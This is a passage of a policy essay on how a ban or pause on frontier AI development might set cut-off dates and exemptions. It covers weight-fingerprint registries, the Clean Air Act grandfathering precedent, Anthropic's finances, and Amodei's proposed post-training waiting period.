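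A registry of fingerprints would close most of this gap. On the first day, each developer would give the inspectors a fingerprint of every weights file for which it claimed an exemption. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the file's contents, and nobody can later train a model to match one already on file, so any model missing from the registry would count as new. Companies could deposit fingerprints with a notary now, before any treaty, in case they need to prove a model's age.

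A registry proves only that a model existed, and a law can still let owners keep a model without an automatic right to use it. The American bill's approval rule comes close to this. An owner with a finished but unreleased model when the law passed would be too late to file a development plan, but could still seek approval to deploy the model. If the rule also covered use inside the company, it would be a fair compromise, since the owner would keep the model but have to let somebody test it before using it.

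### Four possible dates

| Cut-off | Notice to developers | Newest models exempt |
|---|---|---|
| A past date, such as 30 June 2026 | None | Claude Fable 5 |
| Announcement (3 September 2026 for the American bill) | None | Claude Fable 5.1, perhaps GPT-6 Astra |
| Signature or enactment | Months of debate | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and anything finished during the debate |
| Entry into force | Months of debate, then the wait for ratification | Anything finished by then |

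**A past date** prevents a rush to train models before the cut-off, because the cut-off has already passed. Congress can't punish a company for training a model when that was legal, but it can forbid the company to keep running the model from some future date. Customers would then lose every model released since the cut-off, and it is difficult to withdraw a product that people rely on. Some providers also update their models every few hours, and one that didn't keep a copy of the version in service on the cut-off date would have no lawful version to go back to.

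**The announcement date** also prevents a rush, provided that the sponsors put it in the text and companies believe the law will pass. The British government often applies a tax change from the day it announces it, although Parliament passes the law months later, so that people can't rearrange their affairs in between. But a finance minister with a majority almost always gets the tax through, whereas Sanders announced his ban on 3 September in a Congress that was very unlikely to pass it, so companies had no reason to stop work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that day, so a drafter who chose this date would also have to decide whether the cut-off includes models released on the day itself.

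The short summary that Sanders and Casar released gives no cut-off date. Their bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January, so they can pick a date if they reintroduce it. The day of reintroduction would be better than September, because a September cut-off would now exclude several products already on sale.

**Signature or enactment** is the date a lawyer would naturally choose, and it gives developers notice for as long as the political process takes. That process can be slow even at the start. Parliament set the British bill's second reading, the first proper debate, for 13 November, nine weeks after Alex Sobel introduced it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A company that follows the news would have a year or more to prepare for a law like this one.

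A cut-off at **entry into force**, the MIRI draft's choice, gives developers the additional time governments need to ratify. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, 20 months later. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a training run at the end of 20 months would match one that needed about 46 times as much compute at the beginning. At that rate, an agreement with the same interval would exempt models far more capable than those its negotiators had in mind when they signed.

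Governments can deal with the interval by agreeing to stop first and negotiate afterwards. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and persuade China that it is serious, and then try very hard for a deal (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If the deal fails and China races on, Lifland would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Such a standstill fixes the cut-off before anyone can prepare for it, but it is risky because the United States leads by only a few months and cannot be sure how Beijing would respond. A joint standstill would be safer, and some executives have said they could accept one. The findings in the moratorium bill quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support a pause if he knew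 that other countries and companies had paused too.

### Whether a pause protects the companies that are already ahead

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* and asked the world to consider a coordinated pause. In a Straits Times column, *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*, Tham (2026) took the warning seriously but was sceptical of Anthropic. Tham argues that an enforced pause would paralyse smaller firms and "only cement Anthropic's position", because the company already has leading models and an established customer base.

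Anthropic's accounts help test this. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) cites a securities filing showing quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At that rate, the company would need 13 years of revenue to meet those commitments, even if it spent the money on nothing else. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter.

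A company in that position needs its sales to keep growing, and they have grown largely because its models kept improving. The best reply to Tham is that a pause would make the commitments much harder to pay for, so it's hard to believe that Anthropic wants one for the money. But this depends on the kind of pause. If a ban stops new training and leaves inference unlimited, Anthropic could use the computing it has promised to buy to serve more customers, while saving the cost of training successors. No newcomer could lawfully build anything better to take those customers away. On those terms the company might well be better off, even with slower growth.

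How long a freeze protects existing developers depends largely on foreign open-weight models. An American freeze protects Anthropic only until free Chinese models catch up, but the protection lasts if China joins the ban and the releases stop. A ban that works better as a safety measure is therefore also more valuable to the companies it exempts, so drafters who want an effective ban have to address that advantage directly.

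American power stations are a well-documented case of an exemption that lasted longer than intended. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict emission standards for new plants and largely spared existing ones, on the assumption that they would soon wear out and close. Instead, the rules made a new plant more expensive than an old one, so owners kept the old ones running. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that generating units that had started up in 1978 or earlier produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010, along with 75% of the sulphur dioxide and 64% of the nitrogen oxides. For the same amount of electricity, they emitted about 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide as newer units.

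Almost the same incentive applies to language models, and a compute cap strengthens it. A new power plant was expensive but legal, whereas a new model as good as the flagships would be illegal, so owners of exempt models would keep selling them for as long as anyone would buy. Boilers need more repairs as they age, which eventually forced some owners to choose between modernising and closing, but model weights don't wear out. An old model can also become more dangerous when someone puts better software around it, while an old plant emits about as much per unit of electricity as it ever did.

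In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to set a national limit on sulphur dioxide from power plants of any age, and let owners trade permits under it. Total emissions fell a long way, though older units still produced most of what remained in 2010. An AI ban could similarly limit the total computing that companies use to run frontier models, old and new together, or charge an annual fee on each exempt model. An expiry date for exemptions would do more, and it would be easier to enact at the start than after companies had planned around permanent exemptions.

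### Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's own delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. The essay proposes legislation that would slow development without setting a cut-off date. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing, and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the release, or even the training, of a dangerous model.

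Under the proposed waiting period, when a company finished a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, nobody could use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Models already in use would be unaffected. A company that finished a model the day before the law began could use it in research two or three months sooner than if it had finished the day after. That advantage is worth much less than a permanent exemption, so the rush to finish models before the law began would be much smaller.

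The waiting period also settles how unreleased models are treated, since it starts when training ends and covers research inside the company. It protects the leading company less than a freeze would, because it applies each time a company advances the frontier, which the leader does most often. Its weakness is the phrase "significantly greater", because a developer could split one large advance into a series of small ones and argue that none of them qualified.

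Lifland estimates modest effects even under the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. These forecasts are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
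| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment for each new model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

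That is probably right for a company's competitive position. But Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous AI by only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The difference arises because Anthropic continued its research while it postponed the run, so the January run can use any better methods its staff and existing models found.

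Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. Someone who accepts that estimate will think 60 to 90 days per model is too short, and will have to return to caps and decide which models to exempt.

A cut-off date could penalize developers that delay training. Suppose Congress exempted every model whose training had begun by 31 December 2026. A competitor that started in November would keep its new model, while Anthropic, which waited to improve its security, would have no new model to exempt. Companies that expected such a law would have a reason not to wait. Congress could avoid this by letting any company train up to the level of the best exempt model, so that developers that had paused could still catch up after the date.
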